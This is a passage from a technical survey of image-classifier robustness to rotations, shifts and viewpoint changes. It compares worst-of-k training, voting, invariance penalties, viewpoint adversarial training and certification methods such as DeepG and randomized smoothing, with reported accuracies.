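The usual remedy is random augmentation, which transforms each training image at random every time the network sees it. This lowers the mean loss over transformations. In worst-of-k training, the program draws k transformations of the image, runs the network on all of them and trains only on the one with the highest loss. If W stands for the network's weights, the two methods solve

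$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Augmentation:}\quad&\min_W\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L(t(x),y)\big]\\
\text{Worst-of-}k:\quad&\min_W\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{t_1,\dots,t_k\sim T}\Big[\max_{i\le k}L(t_i(x),y)\Big]
\end{aligned}$$

Worst-of-k training is the same as augmentation when k = 1 and approaches the true worst case as k grows. With k = 10, at least one draw falls among the worst tenth of transformations 65% of the time, but among the worst hundredth only about 10% of the time. Worst-of-10 training therefore concentrates on bad transformations but will often miss the very worst, much like Robey and colleagues' CVaR training.

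| Training | Clean images | Random transformation | Worst in grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, augmentation | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% |
| CIFAR-10, worst-of-10 | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet, augmentation | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| ImageNet, worst-of-10 | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

On CIFAR-10, a network trained with augmentation is almost as accurate on randomly transformed images as on clean ones, but a grid search still finds a transformation that causes misclassification for about four images in ten. Testing with random transformations alone would have made the network look nearly invariant.

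The ImageNet results are harder to interpret because augmentation also reduced accuracy on clean images by ten points. Worst-of-10 training draws from the same transformations and caused no such loss, so the transformations alone cannot explain it. The difference in clean accuracy accounts for only part of worst-of-10's advantage, because its worst-case accuracy was 69% of its clean accuracy, compared with 50% for augmentation and 41% for standard training.

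Widening the training range to 40 degrees and about 13% of the image size raised the worst-case accuracy of worst-of-10 training to 71.2% on CIFAR-10 but lowered it to 50.2% on ImageNet.

Engstrom and colleagues report that worst-of-10 training takes about six times as long as standard training. Each image requires ten forward passes and one backward pass instead of one of each. If the two kinds of pass take equally long, this is 5.5 times as much computation. Training on the whole grid would have multiplied the time by several hundred.

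### Voting over transformed copies

After training, a defender can also classify several randomly transformed copies of each image and choose the most common label. Engstrom and colleagues rotated the copies by up to 15 degrees and shifted them by up to 5% of the image size.

With worst-of-10 training over the original range, voting raised worst-case accuracy from 69.2% to 77.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 52.8% to 56.5% on ImageNet. The best CIFAR-10 result, 81.5%, came from combining voting with the wider training range. The wider range makes sense with voting because a copy of an image that an attacker has already turned by 30 degrees can end up at 45.

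Voting cannot replace training a network to withstand transformations. For a CIFAR-10 network with standard training, voting raised worst-case accuracy only from 2.8% to 7.9% and lowered accuracy on clean images from 92.6% to 80.4%. On MNIST, it lowered worst-case accuracy from 26.0% to 18.8%. Most of the copies used in the vote are also views that such a network handles badly.

Nor does voting stop an attacker who can perturb pixels, because it is a randomized defence of the kind that EOT can break.

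### Rewarding the same answer in every view

Worst-of-k training tells the network the right label for a rotated image, but not that the image is a rotated version of one it has already seen. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, added a penalty for any difference between the two outputs. If f(x) is the list of class probabilities, the loss for one image is

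$$L(f(t(x)),\,y)+\lambda\,D\big(f(t(x)),\,f(x)\big),\qquad D(p,q)=\sum_c p_c\log\frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two lists are identical. Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives the true class a probability of 90% for the original image and 60% for the rotated image. It classifies both images correctly, but D is 0.31. If the probability for the rotated image rises to 80%, D falls to 0.04. The program draws ten transformations and uses the one with the largest divergence.

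On CIFAR-10, with the same 775-point grid, the penalty raised worst-case accuracy from 71.2% to 77.5%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 91.8% to 90.4%. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, worst-case accuracy rose from 90.4% to 92.7%. The researchers chose λ by accuracy on the test images, which slightly favours the penalized networks, but they found improvements over a wide range of values.

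The penalty also improved plain augmentation, which applies one random transformation per image and doesn't search for bad ones. It raised worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 58.3% to 73.5%, a higher accuracy than worst-of-10 training reached without the penalty. Searching over 20 transformations instead of 10 took about three times as long and brought only small gains.

Five steps of gradient search worked better in training than ten random draws, raising worst-case accuracy from 75.9% to 77.8% for one version of the penalty. This is surprising because gradient search is a poor attack. Training can apparently benefit from examples that are merely harder than average, whereas an attack succeeds on an image only if it finds a transformation that makes the network fail.

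Some networks have symmetry built into their structure. Yang and colleagues tested one designed to treat an image the same way after a quarter turn or a reflection, though this doesn't guarantee the same treatment after a turn of 20 degrees. With standard training, its worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 16.9%. Adding random rotations raised this to 71.6%, slightly below the ordinary network with augmentation and the penalty.

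The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, robustness to transformations need not reduce accuracy on clean images. The proof sorts images into sets whose members are transformed versions of one another, and assumes that the true label depends only on the set. The angle of a rotated image then carries no information about the label, so a network can ignore it without losing accuracy. House numbers satisfy this assumption for rotations of up to 30 degrees, though not for half turns, which make a 6 look like a 9. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, so it does not rule out small losses like the one on CIFAR-10.

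### Difficult viewpoints of solid objects

Rotating a photograph of a chair doesn't show its underside, so *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* uses neural radiance fields to train for changes of viewpoint in three dimensions. These are small networks that are fitted to pictures of an object from many sides and can then render it from new positions. Six numbers describe a viewpoint, three for the camera's rotation and three for its position.

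The training method, VIAT, learns a distribution of difficult viewpoints p_i for each object i:

$$\min_W\ \sum_i\ \max_{p_i}\ \Big\{\mathbb{E}_{v\sim p_i}\big[L(f_W(R_i(v)),\,y_i)\big]+\lambda H(p_i)\Big\}$$

R_i(v) is the picture of the object from viewpoint v, and H is the entropy, which is higher when the distribution is more spread out. Here the program optimizes the distribution of views and keeps the object's appearance fixed, whereas in EOT the attacker does the reverse.

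Each distribution is a mixture of 15 bell curves, because an object usually has several separate regions of bad viewpoints. The program estimates gradients from the classifier's outputs, as a black-box attacker would, because backpropagating through the renderer takes too much memory. To save time, it updates only one object per class in each round after the first. Half of the time, it also uses the distribution of another object in the same class, because similar objects, such as two sofas, tend to have similar bad viewpoints.

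The researchers built 1,000 synthetic objects in 100 ImageNet classes and kept a tenth for testing. They compared VIAT with training on extra renderings from typical or random viewpoints.

| Training | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, adversarial viewpoints | ViT-B/16, photographs | ViT-B/16, adversarial viewpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.6% | 9.0% | 92.9% | 29.1% |
| Typical viewpoints added | 85.8% | 19.3% | 92.8% | 46.5% |
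| Random viewpoints added | 85.8% | 33.5% | 92.8% | 67.3% |
| VIAT | 85.7% | 59.6% | 92.6% | 83.1% |

As with flat rotations, random sampling helped, and concentrating on difficult cases helped considerably more. Accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly changed.

The gains were much smaller on real objects. In videos of five kinds of household object, VIAT raised ResNet-50's accuracy by amounts ranging from 0.5 points for shoes to 5.5 points for cameras. On ObjectNet, a collection of photographs with unusual poses and backgrounds, accuracy rose from 35.9% to 37.4%. These pictures do not show each object from its worst angle, so there was less to gain, but they are closer to what a camera would normally capture.

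### Vision-language models and viewpoint

*Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) extended the tests to vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text and can classify an image by comparing it with the names of the classes. The tests used ImageNet-V+, a set of 100,000 renderings from viewpoints chosen to fool ViT-B/16.

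| Model and image network | Photographs | Renderings from many viewpoints | Adversarial viewpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 65.1% | 53.4% | 2.5% |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 82.0% | 76.2% | 48.5% |
| BLIP, ViT-B/16 | 70.0% | 70.7% | 40.1% |
| BLIP-2, ViT-G/14 | 77.4% | 83.8% | 57.9% |

The paper measures each model's drop in accuracy relative to the photographs, which mixes the effect of viewpoint with that of switching to synthetic objects. Comparing the two columns of renderings isolates viewpoint better, and there BLIP-2 lost 26 points and the larger CLIP model lost 28. Viewpoints chosen to fool these particular models would probably have lowered their accuracy further.

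A ViT-B/16 trained with VIAT scored 75.5% on the same benchmark, well above BLIP-2. But the model had trained on about 900 of the benchmark's 1,000 objects, so its score mostly reflects accuracy on new views of familiar objects. The vision-language models had no training on these objects.

CLIP dates from 2021 and BLIP-2 from January 2023, so the table is a historical baseline, not an estimate for 2026 models. Larger models did better in these tests, which gives some reason to expect progress. The 2026 attacks on models that control robots, such as *Tex3D*, use optimized perturbations, so their success rates do not measure the effect of an unusual viewpoint alone.

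### Training on perturbations that survive transformations

Ordinary adversarial training computes a PGD perturbation for each training image and teaches the network the right label for the result. In principle, it can also stop EOT. Bilinear interpolation takes weighted averages, so moving a perturbation to new pixels cannot make any of its values larger than ε. Every view of the perturbed image therefore lies within ε of the same view of the clean image, which gives

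$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[L(t(x+\delta),y)\big]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{t}\Big[\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(t(x)+\eta,\,y)\Big]$$

An attacker who can choose a new perturbation η for every view can do at least as much damage as one who must use a single δ for all of them. A network that withstands PGD in each view separately would therefore withstand EOT with the same budget. This argument fails if bright light doubles the perturbation. It also doesn't cover patches, whose pixels can take any value.

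In *Augmenting Model Robustness with Transformation-Invariant Attacks*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier directly on EOT-style perturbations. The classifier averages a network's outputs over a fixed list of crops, eight for CIFAR-10 and nine for MNIST. Each training step uses PGD to search for one perturbation that raises the total loss over all the crops.

On CIFAR-10, this classifier reached 54.4% accuracy under a seven-step PGD attack with ε = 8/255. Ordinary adversarial training reached 49.7% in one of the paper's tables and 47.3% in another, so the gain was about 5 to 7 points. Accuracy on clean images rose slightly, from 87.3% to 87.9%. Under a 20-step attack, the classifier's accuracy fell to 50.3%.

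Yao and colleagues also used MNIST to test whether the shared perturbation was responsible. Training with a separate perturbation for each crop gave 93.4% accuracy under attack, close to the 93.2% of ordinary adversarial training. Training with one perturbation for all nine crops gave 95.7%. According to the inequality above, the separate perturbations are the stronger attack, so training on them should have helped at least as much if the optimization had worked perfectly. The researchers suspect that the separate perturbations push the network's shared weights in contradictory directions.

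These experiments cover only mild transformations. Rotations of up to 4 degrees also improved robustness, but rotations of up to 30 degrees had little effect on CIFAR-10, possibly because the network was too small to learn them. The researchers did not test whether the trained network could resist a perturbed object in front of a moving camera.

### Whether pixel robustness reduces spatial robustness

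A defender may have to compromise between protection from unfavorable views and protection from perturbations. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves that, in an artificial task with two classes, robustness to small pixel changes almost excludes robustness to shifts. Each image has one pixel that strongly indicates the class and many that indicate it weakly. Small changes to every pixel can reverse the weak evidence, so a network that resists them must rely on the strong pixel. But shifting the image by up to 3 pixels in each direction can put that pixel in any of 49 positions, hiding it among the others.

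This does not contradict Yang and colleagues' theorem, which compares spatial robustness with accuracy on clean images and does not involve pixel perturbations.

Evidence from real networks for a conflict between pixel and spatial robustness depends heavily on the attack used to measure spatial robustness. Engstrom and colleagues tested networks adversarially trained against pixel perturbations. On MNIST, these networks had 1.2% accuracy under the grid attack, compared with 26.0% for networks with standard training, which supports a conflict. The CIFAR-10 results were less clear.

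| Attack on CIFAR-10 networks | Standard training | Pixel-based adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 80.2% |
| One random transformation | 60.9% | 58.3% |
| Gradient search | 62.7% | 33.2% |
| Worst of 10 random transformations | 20.1% | 19.4% |
| Grid of 775 | 2.8% | 6.0% |

The pixel-trained network looks far weaker under gradient search, but almost no different under ten random tries and slightly stronger under the grid. The gap under gradient search may arise only because adversarial training makes the loss easier to climb. *Joint Adversarial Training*, another paper from 2019, also describes pixel-trained networks as less robust to spatial attacks.

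Sun and colleagues found that training on pixel attacks made networks much less accurate under a gradient-based attack that rotates, shifts, scales and shears the image. On CIFAR-10, averaged over several attack strengths, accuracy was 57.3% for an ordinary network and 18.9% for a pixel-trained one. On Caltech-256, a collection of larger photographs, it fell from 49.7% to 21.7%. Given the table above, part of this gap may arise because gradient search works poorly on the ordinary network. Training on spatial attacks also lowered the CIFAR-10 figure, to 41.0%, when it should have raised it, which points to the same explanation.

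Their experiments also show that "spatial robustness" covers more than one property. A flow-based attack moves each pixel by its own small amount, which distorts edges locally without turning the whole picture. Pixel-based training raised accuracy under this attack from 9.3% to 72.3% on CIFAR-10. Sun and colleagues' explanation for the contrast is that pixel-trained networks respond mainly to the outlines of objects, while those trained on rotations and shifts respond to pixels spread across the image.

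Training on several attacks at once achieved a reasonable compromise. When Sun and colleagues averaged the losses from clean images, PGD, flow-based attacks and rotation-type attacks, the CIFAR-10 network scored 49.7% under PGD and 65.0% under the rotation-type attack. A network trained only on PGD had scored 70.2% and 18.9%. Adjusting the weights of the four losses during training raised the averaged version's scores slightly, to 51.7% and 66.4%.

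The adjustable weights mattered more when the PGD perturbations in training were too strong. With ε = 16/255, plain averaging reduced accuracy on clean images from an ordinary network's 91.4% to 56.4%. One setting of the adjustable version kept it at 82.6%. That setting lowered accuracy under PGD from 64.1% to 53.7% but raised accuracy under the rotation-type attack from 51.4% to 66.6%.

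## Proving that a network withstands a range of transformations

Engstrom and colleagues' grid search tried angles two degrees apart, but a camera can turn by any fraction of a degree. A network that classifies a picture correctly at 10 and 12 degrees may still get it wrong at 11.3. A finer grid narrows the gaps, but each gap still contains infinitely many untested angles. To rule out errors over the whole range, a defender needs a proof, called a certificate, that covers every angle in it.

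### What a certificate covers

A certificate concerns one image x, one model f and one range S of parameters, such as all angles between −10 and 10 degrees. It proves that

$$f(t_\theta(x))=f(x)\quad\text{for every }\theta\in S$$

where t_θ is the transformation with parameter θ. The proof does not carry over to a second photograph of the same object, to an angle of 10.5 degrees, or to the same network after further training.

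Researchers therefore run the proof on many test images and report the certified accuracy, the share of images that the model classifies correctly and the proof covers. A proof can fail even when no angle causes an error. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) explains that certifiers can be much faster because they don't have to recognize when a network is not robust. The true worst-case accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under the best known attack.

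Trying every case is a valid proof if the number of cases is finite. In *TSS*, Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) mention this option for shifts by whole pixels. Shifts of up to 4 pixels in each direction, for example, produce only 81 pictures to check. Rotation with bilinear interpolation changes the pixel values continuously, so it needs a different kind of proof.

### Bounding every pixel

Deterministic certifiers first work out how low and how high each pixel can go over an interval of parameters. Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, give an example with an image of three by three pixels and scaling by up to 2% in either direction. The top middle pixel has the value 0.50 and the centre pixel below it has 0.49. After scaling, the top middle pixel takes between 98% and 100% of its old value, plus between 0% and 2% of the centre pixel's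 value. Its limits are therefore

$$0.98\times0.50+0\times0.49=0.49\quad\text{and}\quad1\times0.50+0.02\times0.49\approx0.51$$

No scaling reaches the upper limit, because weights of 100% and 2% never occur together. The true value stays between 0.49 and 0.50. The interval is wider than this range, but it is enough for the proof because it contains every possible value.

The certifier then passes these intervals through the network, a method called interval bound propagation. Let m hold the midpoints of a layer's input intervals and r their half-widths. A layer with weights W and constants b has outputs between

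$$Wm+b-|W|\,r\quad\text{and}\quad Wm+b+|W|\,r$$

Many layers are followed by a step that replaces negative numbers with zero, and the certifier applies this step to both ends of each interval. The proof succeeds if the lowest possible output score of the true class is above the highest possible score of every other class.

The intervals get looser as they pass through the network. In the example, the left middle pixel lies between 0.52 and 0.54. If a unit in the first layer computes three times the top middle pixel minus twice the left middle one, the formula gives an interval of 0.39 to 0.49, although the result actually stays between 0.43 and 0.44. Shrinking the picture darkens both pixels together, but the calculation allows one to be at its lowest while the other is at its highest.

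The remedy is to split the range of parameters into small pieces and certify each one separately. If the proof succeeds for every piece, it holds for the whole range. For rotations of MNIST digits by up to 30 degrees, Yang and colleagues used 240 pieces of 0.25 degrees each. For CIFAR-10 and rotations of up to 10 degrees, they needed 100,000 pieces. With two parameters, the numbers of pieces multiply, so shifts of up to 2 pixels horizontally and vertically, in pieces of 0.05 pixels, make 6,400 combinations.

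### Bounds that follow the angle

*Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunovic, Baader and colleagues, 2019) replaced the constant limits with straight lines. If a pixel darkens steadily as the picture turns, a sloping line stays much closer to its value than a constant does. The lines also preserve some of the connection between pixels, because every line depends on the same angle.

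The DeepG system finds each line in three steps. In the paper's example, one pixel in an image of a digit changes as the image rotates by any angle from 0 to 0.785 radians (45 degrees).

1. The program samples five angles φ between 0.1 and 0.7 radians and computes the pixel's value at each, from 0.98 down to 0.44. It then finds the line that lies below all five values and as close to them as possible, which is 1.07 − 0.90φ.
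2. This line is not yet a valid lower limit. At φ = 0 it gives 1.07, although no pixel value can exceed 1. The program therefore computes how fast the pixel's value can change with the angle. Knowing this maximum rate, called a Lipschitz constant, it can limit how far the value falls below the line between any two angles it has checked. It keeps splitting the interval where the violation could be largest, and arrives at 0.08 with a tolerance of 0.02.
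3. The program lowers the line by the sum of the two, to 0.97 − 0.90φ, which holds at every angle in the interval.

The same procedure gives an upper line, and an existing verifier propagates both lines through the network. The procedure uses samples only to find a good line, so an unlucky sample loosens the limits without invalidating the proof.

On MNIST digits rotated by up to 30 degrees, DeepG certified 87.8% of the images that the network classified correctly, compared with 7.1% for constant intervals. For shifts of up to 2 pixels, it certified 77.0%, and constant intervals certified none.

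The share of images that can be certified depends heavily on how the network was trained. For the same shifts, DeepG certified 12.0% of correctly classified digits for a network with standard training and 46.5% for one trained on randomly shifted digits. Adding PGD perturbations to the training raised this to 77.0%, because the network then also tolerates the slack in the pixel bounds, which acts like noise. For the network trained only on shifted digits, 100 random shifts per image caused errors on 4% of the images, so about half had neither a proof nor a known failure.

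Larger networks took much longer to verify. For rotations of up to 2 degrees, the verifier certified 91.1% of the CIFAR-10 images that a small residual network classified correctly, but it took an average of 528 seconds per image.

### Training for the proof, and faster proofs

Yang and colleagues went back to constant intervals, which are fast to compute, and trained the network so that loose bounds would be good enough. For each batch of training images, the program draws a random angle θ and computes every image's pixel bounds over a small interval around it. The loss for one image is

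$$\kappa\,L\big(f(t_\theta(x)),y\big)+(1-\kappa)\,L\big(\hat f(t_{[\theta-\nu,\,\theta+\nu]}(x)),y\big)$$

Here f is the list of class scores. The second term uses f̂, the worst scores the bounds allow, with the true class at its lower limit and every other class at its upper limit. ν is half the width of the interval, and κ falls from 1 to 0.5 during training.

This requires new bounds at every training step. The interpolation weights depend on the angle and image size but not on the image's content, so the program computes them once and reuses them for every image.

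Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, instead made DeepG itself faster. The team, from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, wants to verify networks that detect runways during landing. Their version, Super-DeepG, replaces the step-by-step searches with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. The table compares certified accuracy under rotation, as a share of all test images.

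| Method | Images and range | Certified accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balunovic and colleagues | MNIST, ±30° | 86.0% | 19.12 |
| Yang and colleagues | MNIST, ±30° | 94.2% | 0.00045 |
| Cohen and colleagues | MNIST, ±30° | 98.0% | 0.40 |
| Balunovic and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ±10° | 65.0% | 78.18 |
| Yang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ±10° | 63.2% | 0.465 |
| Cohen and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ±10° | 65.0% | 1.90 |
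| Yang and colleagues | Tiny ImageNet, ±5° | 17.4% | 1.006 |
| Cohen and colleagues | Tiny ImageNet, ±5° | 18.0% | 3.73 |

Small differences in the table mean little. Yang and colleagues certified full test sets of 10,000 images, while the other two groups used 100 images, which gives a result near 65% a standard error of almost 5 percentage points. The groups also used different networks and computers.

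The MNIST results show how much a certificate can understate a network's robustness. With pieces of 6 degrees, both DeepG and Super-DeepG certified 86 of 100 digits. With pieces of 1 degree, both certified 98, which is every digit the network classified correctly. No harmful angle existed for the 12 additional digits, but the bounds from the larger pieces were too loose to prove it. With the finer pieces, DeepG took 211 seconds per digit and Super-DeepG took 0.40. Part of this 526-fold speedup comes from hardware, because DeepG ran on an ordinary processor and Super-DeepG on a graphics card.

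More elaborate bounds can reduce the need for splitting. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) bounds each pixel with piecewise linear functions. In Cohen and colleagues' comparison, this method certified 91% of the digits using 6-degree pieces but took 28.3 seconds per image. Using many small pieces with simple bounds therefore worked better.

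Constant intervals depend on special training. On the CIFAR-10 network from the DeepG experiments, Yang and colleagues' verifier stopped improving at 23%, no matter how finely Cohen and colleagues split the range. Sloping lines reached 65% on the same network.

Yang and colleagues also certified a network that predicts a car's steering angle from a picture of the road. For rotations of up to 2 degrees, the network with ordinary training had a certified range of 180 degrees, which rules out no steering angle. Their training reduced the range to an average of 5.4 degrees and lowered the average error on unrotated pictures from 6.07 to 5.36 degrees.

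The certificates for photographs remain modest. On Tiny ImageNet, which has small pictures in 200 classes, the network in Yang and colleagues' row classified only 32.2% of pictures correctly before any rotation.

### Turning a vote into a proof

Randomized smoothing proves robustness without bounding the values inside the network. The program classifies many randomly transformed copies of the image and outputs the most common class, much like Engstrom and colleagues' vote over rotated copies, but it also uses the size of the majority to prove that the output withstands a range of transformations. The proof applies only to the voting classifier, and the network may still misclassify individual copies.

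Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, proved this for transformations whose parameters simply add up. Suppose the program draws each parameter from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If the top class has a probability of at least p_A and every other class at most p_B, the vote stays the same for every change of the parameter up to

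$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Φ⁻¹ turns a share of the bell curve back into a position on it, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

The simplest case is a brightness shift without clipping, which adds the same number to every pixel value. Suppose σ is 0.1 and the top class has a probability of at least 0.9, so no other class can have more than 0.1. The radius is then 0.05 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.128. Brightening or darkening the picture by up to 0.128 on a scale from 0 to 1 therefore cannot change the vote.

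Brightening the picture by γ moves the bell curve of offsets by γ. The old and new curves overlap, so most of the offsets that gave the top class are still likely. In the worst case, all the offsets that cause errors lie on the side towards which the curve moves. Even then, the top class keeps a probability of at least Φ(1.28 − γ/σ), which is 78% for a shift of 0.05, 61% for 0.1 and exactly 50% at the radius.

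The example fails if pixel values are clipped at 1. Brightening a pixel of 0.98 by 0.05 then raises it only to 1, and darkening it by 0.05 lowers it to 0.95. The proof requires the two changes to add up to zero, but they leave the pixel 0.03 darker.

The program also has to estimate p_A from a limited number of copies. If all 1,000 copies get the same class, p_A is at least 99.3% with 99.9% confidence, and the radius in the example is about 0.25. Using 100,000 copies that all get the same class raises the radius only to about 0.38.

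Yang and colleagues object that such a certificate can be wrong, which may be unacceptable in a car, and that each prediction may take up to 10,000 runs of the network. The first objection is weaker than it sounds, because the defender chooses the error probability and can lower it by using more copies. The extra computation is harder to avoid, since the system has to repeat the vote for every picture it classifies, whereas a deterministic certificate adds no computation after the proof.

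Li and colleagues extended the method to blur, contrast changes and shifts, and to combinations of these with brightness changes. On ImageNet, they certified 61.4% of 500 test images against any combination of brightness and contrast changes of up to 40%. An undefended network misclassified every image when an attacker chose the worst combination. *General Lipschitz* (2023) covers other sequences of transformations for which applying the sequence twice has the same effect as applying it once with a different parameter.

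### Why interpolation breaks the argument

Rotating a picture by 15 degrees twice does not give quite the same pixels as rotating it once by 30 degrees, because the program interpolates twice. For example, shifting a row of alternating black and white pixels by half a pixel averages each pair of neighbours and turns the whole row grey, and shifting it back leaves it grey.

In a vote over rotations, a picture the attacker has rotated has already been interpolated once before the program rotates it again. Its copies therefore differ slightly from copies of the original, and the network could respond differently to them. Scaling causes the same problem.

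Fischer and colleagues added a second vote inside the first. For each rotated copy, the program adds random noise to the pixels thousands of times and takes the majority answer. For pixel noise, the radius formula gives a straight-line distance between pictures. If the interpolation error is smaller than this radius, it cannot change the inner vote, and the outer vote behaves as if the rotations added up exactly.

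The MNIST experiments used an allowed error of 0.45 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. The formula then requires an inner majority of at least 96%. With 200 rotations and 10,000 noisy copies of each, one prediction takes two million runs of the network, which take about 22 seconds.

The way to find the size of the error depends on what the defender wants to know. If the original test image is available, the program can measure the error for that image. A deployed system receives only the rotated picture, so Fischer and colleagues either used training images to estimate a limit on the error that should hold for nearly all new images, or computed every original that could have produced the picture received. For 91 of 100 digits that an attacker had rotated by up to 30 degrees, they used the estimated limit to prove that the vote matched the one for the unrotated digit, and the vote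 was correct.

Raising the error limit covers more images but lowers certified accuracy. On ImageNet, a limit of 0.95 covered 75% of images and gave 12% certified accuracy at 30 degrees, while a limit of 1.35 covered 99% and gave 6%.

Li and colleagues dropped the vote over rotations and kept only the vote over pixel noise. Their program rotates the picture to each angle on a fixed list and computes the noise radius there. If the picture at every angle in between lies within the radius of one of these rotated pictures, the proof covers the whole range. With noise of 0.25 and a 90% majority, for example, the radius is 0.32. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, this allows each value to change by about 1.5 steps on the scale of 0 to 255, so the listed angles must be close together.

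To check the gaps, the program samples many finer angles between each pair of listed angles and adds a margin for how much the picture can change between the finer angles. The margin is larger for pixels far from the centre and near sharp edges. The researchers also black out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the picture, because corners entering or leaving the frame would cause sudden jumps. On CIFAR-10, they used 556 listed angles with 200 finer ones in each gap. The network doesn't have to classify the pictures at the finer angles, and the error calculation took less than 2 seconds per image.

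| Rotation | Fischer and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ±50° | 82% | 97.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ±10° | 37% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ±30° | 22% | 63.6% |
| ImageNet, ±30° | 16% | 30.4% |

The figures for Fischer and colleagues include their later correction of a programming error in the published version. Finding the largest interpolation error for pictures as big as ImageNet's took too long, so they estimated it from samples. Their ImageNet result therefore formally holds only against an attacker who tries random angles, whereas a full certificate, such as Li and colleagues' 30.4%, covers every angle.

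Making a network's robustness provable can reduce its ordinary performance. Under the strongest rotation attacks on ImageNet, Li and colleagues' classifier kept 37.8% accuracy and an undefended network kept 37.0%. For scaling by up to 30%, the undefended network kept 49.8% and their classifier kept 36.4%, with a certified accuracy of 26.4%. Smoothing greatly improved resistance to brightness and contrast changes, but its main benefit for rotation and scaling of photographs is the proof.

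### Camera movement, viewpoint and weather

The deterministic results above cover changes to a flat image, such as rotation, shifting, scaling and shear. When a camera moves sideways, near objects shift more than distant ones and hidden surfaces come into view. A single photograph doesn't contain those surfaces, so no calculation on its pixels can bound how they would look.

Ruan and colleagues proposed ViewRS, a smoothing method in which the viewpoint is the parameter that varies. The method takes a vote over random viewpoints, and if the majority is large enough, the answer stays the same for all small changes of viewpoint within a computed radius. They point out that a picture alone does not determine how an object would look from elsewhere, so the method needs a 3D model that can render the object. The proof therefore covers the rendered object but not any difference between the rendering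 and a real photograph.

Other changes have no convenient parameter. *GSmooth* (2022) criticizes earlier smoothing methods for handling only transformations with simple mathematical properties. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that geometric formulas cannot describe changes in weather or facial features, and uses text prompts to define them instead. Such a proof is relevant to actual rain or fog only to the extent that the prompt matches them.

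The geometric certificates do not cover glare, uneven shadows, printing errors or lens blur. Super-DeepG could prove that a network recognizes a runway picture at every angle within 5 degrees, but a real camera that tilts by 3 degrees may also record a different exposure, which the proof would not cover. Cohen and colleagues have so far certified only classifiers and name object detection as the next step.

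### Adding the attacker's perturbation

Most of these certificates also don't cover EOT attacks. They apply to rotated versions of a given picture x, but an attacker who adds a perturbation δ presents a different picture, x + δ. A certifier given the altered picture may even certify a wrong answer. If EOT has made the network classify a cat as guacamole at every angle within 45 degrees, a successful certificate would confirm that the answer is constant over that range.

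Li and colleagues certified robustness to a combination of rotation, brightness change and an added perturbation whose total size, measured by straight-line distance, was at most 0.05.

| Images and range | Rotation and brightness | With added perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ±50°, brightness ±20% | 97.0% | 96.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ±10°, brightness ±10% | 70.2% | 64.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ±30°, brightness ±20% | 61.4% | 55.2% |
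| ImageNet, ±30°, brightness ±20% | 26.8% | 26.6% |

The small losses are less encouraging than they look because the certified perturbation is tiny, at most 0.05. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour picture, that is about a thirtieth of one brightness step. An attacker who changes every value of the picture by 8/255 makes a total change of about 12.2, more than 240 times the certified limit. Li and colleagues describe these combinations as covering an attacker who carries out the transformation imprecisely, which is more accurate than describing them as protection against EOT.

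In principle, interval bounds could include a full-sized perturbation. Interpolation cannot make any value of δ larger than ε, so the certifier would only have to widen each pixel's interval by ε at both ends. But for rotations on CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues' pixel intervals averaged about 0.00005 wide, and a budget of 8/255 would add 0.063, over a thousand times as much. Splitting the range of angles more finely would not reduce this added width. Even without rotation, the best comparable results they cite for Tiny ImageNet certified only 15.9% of images against changes of 1/255 per pixel.
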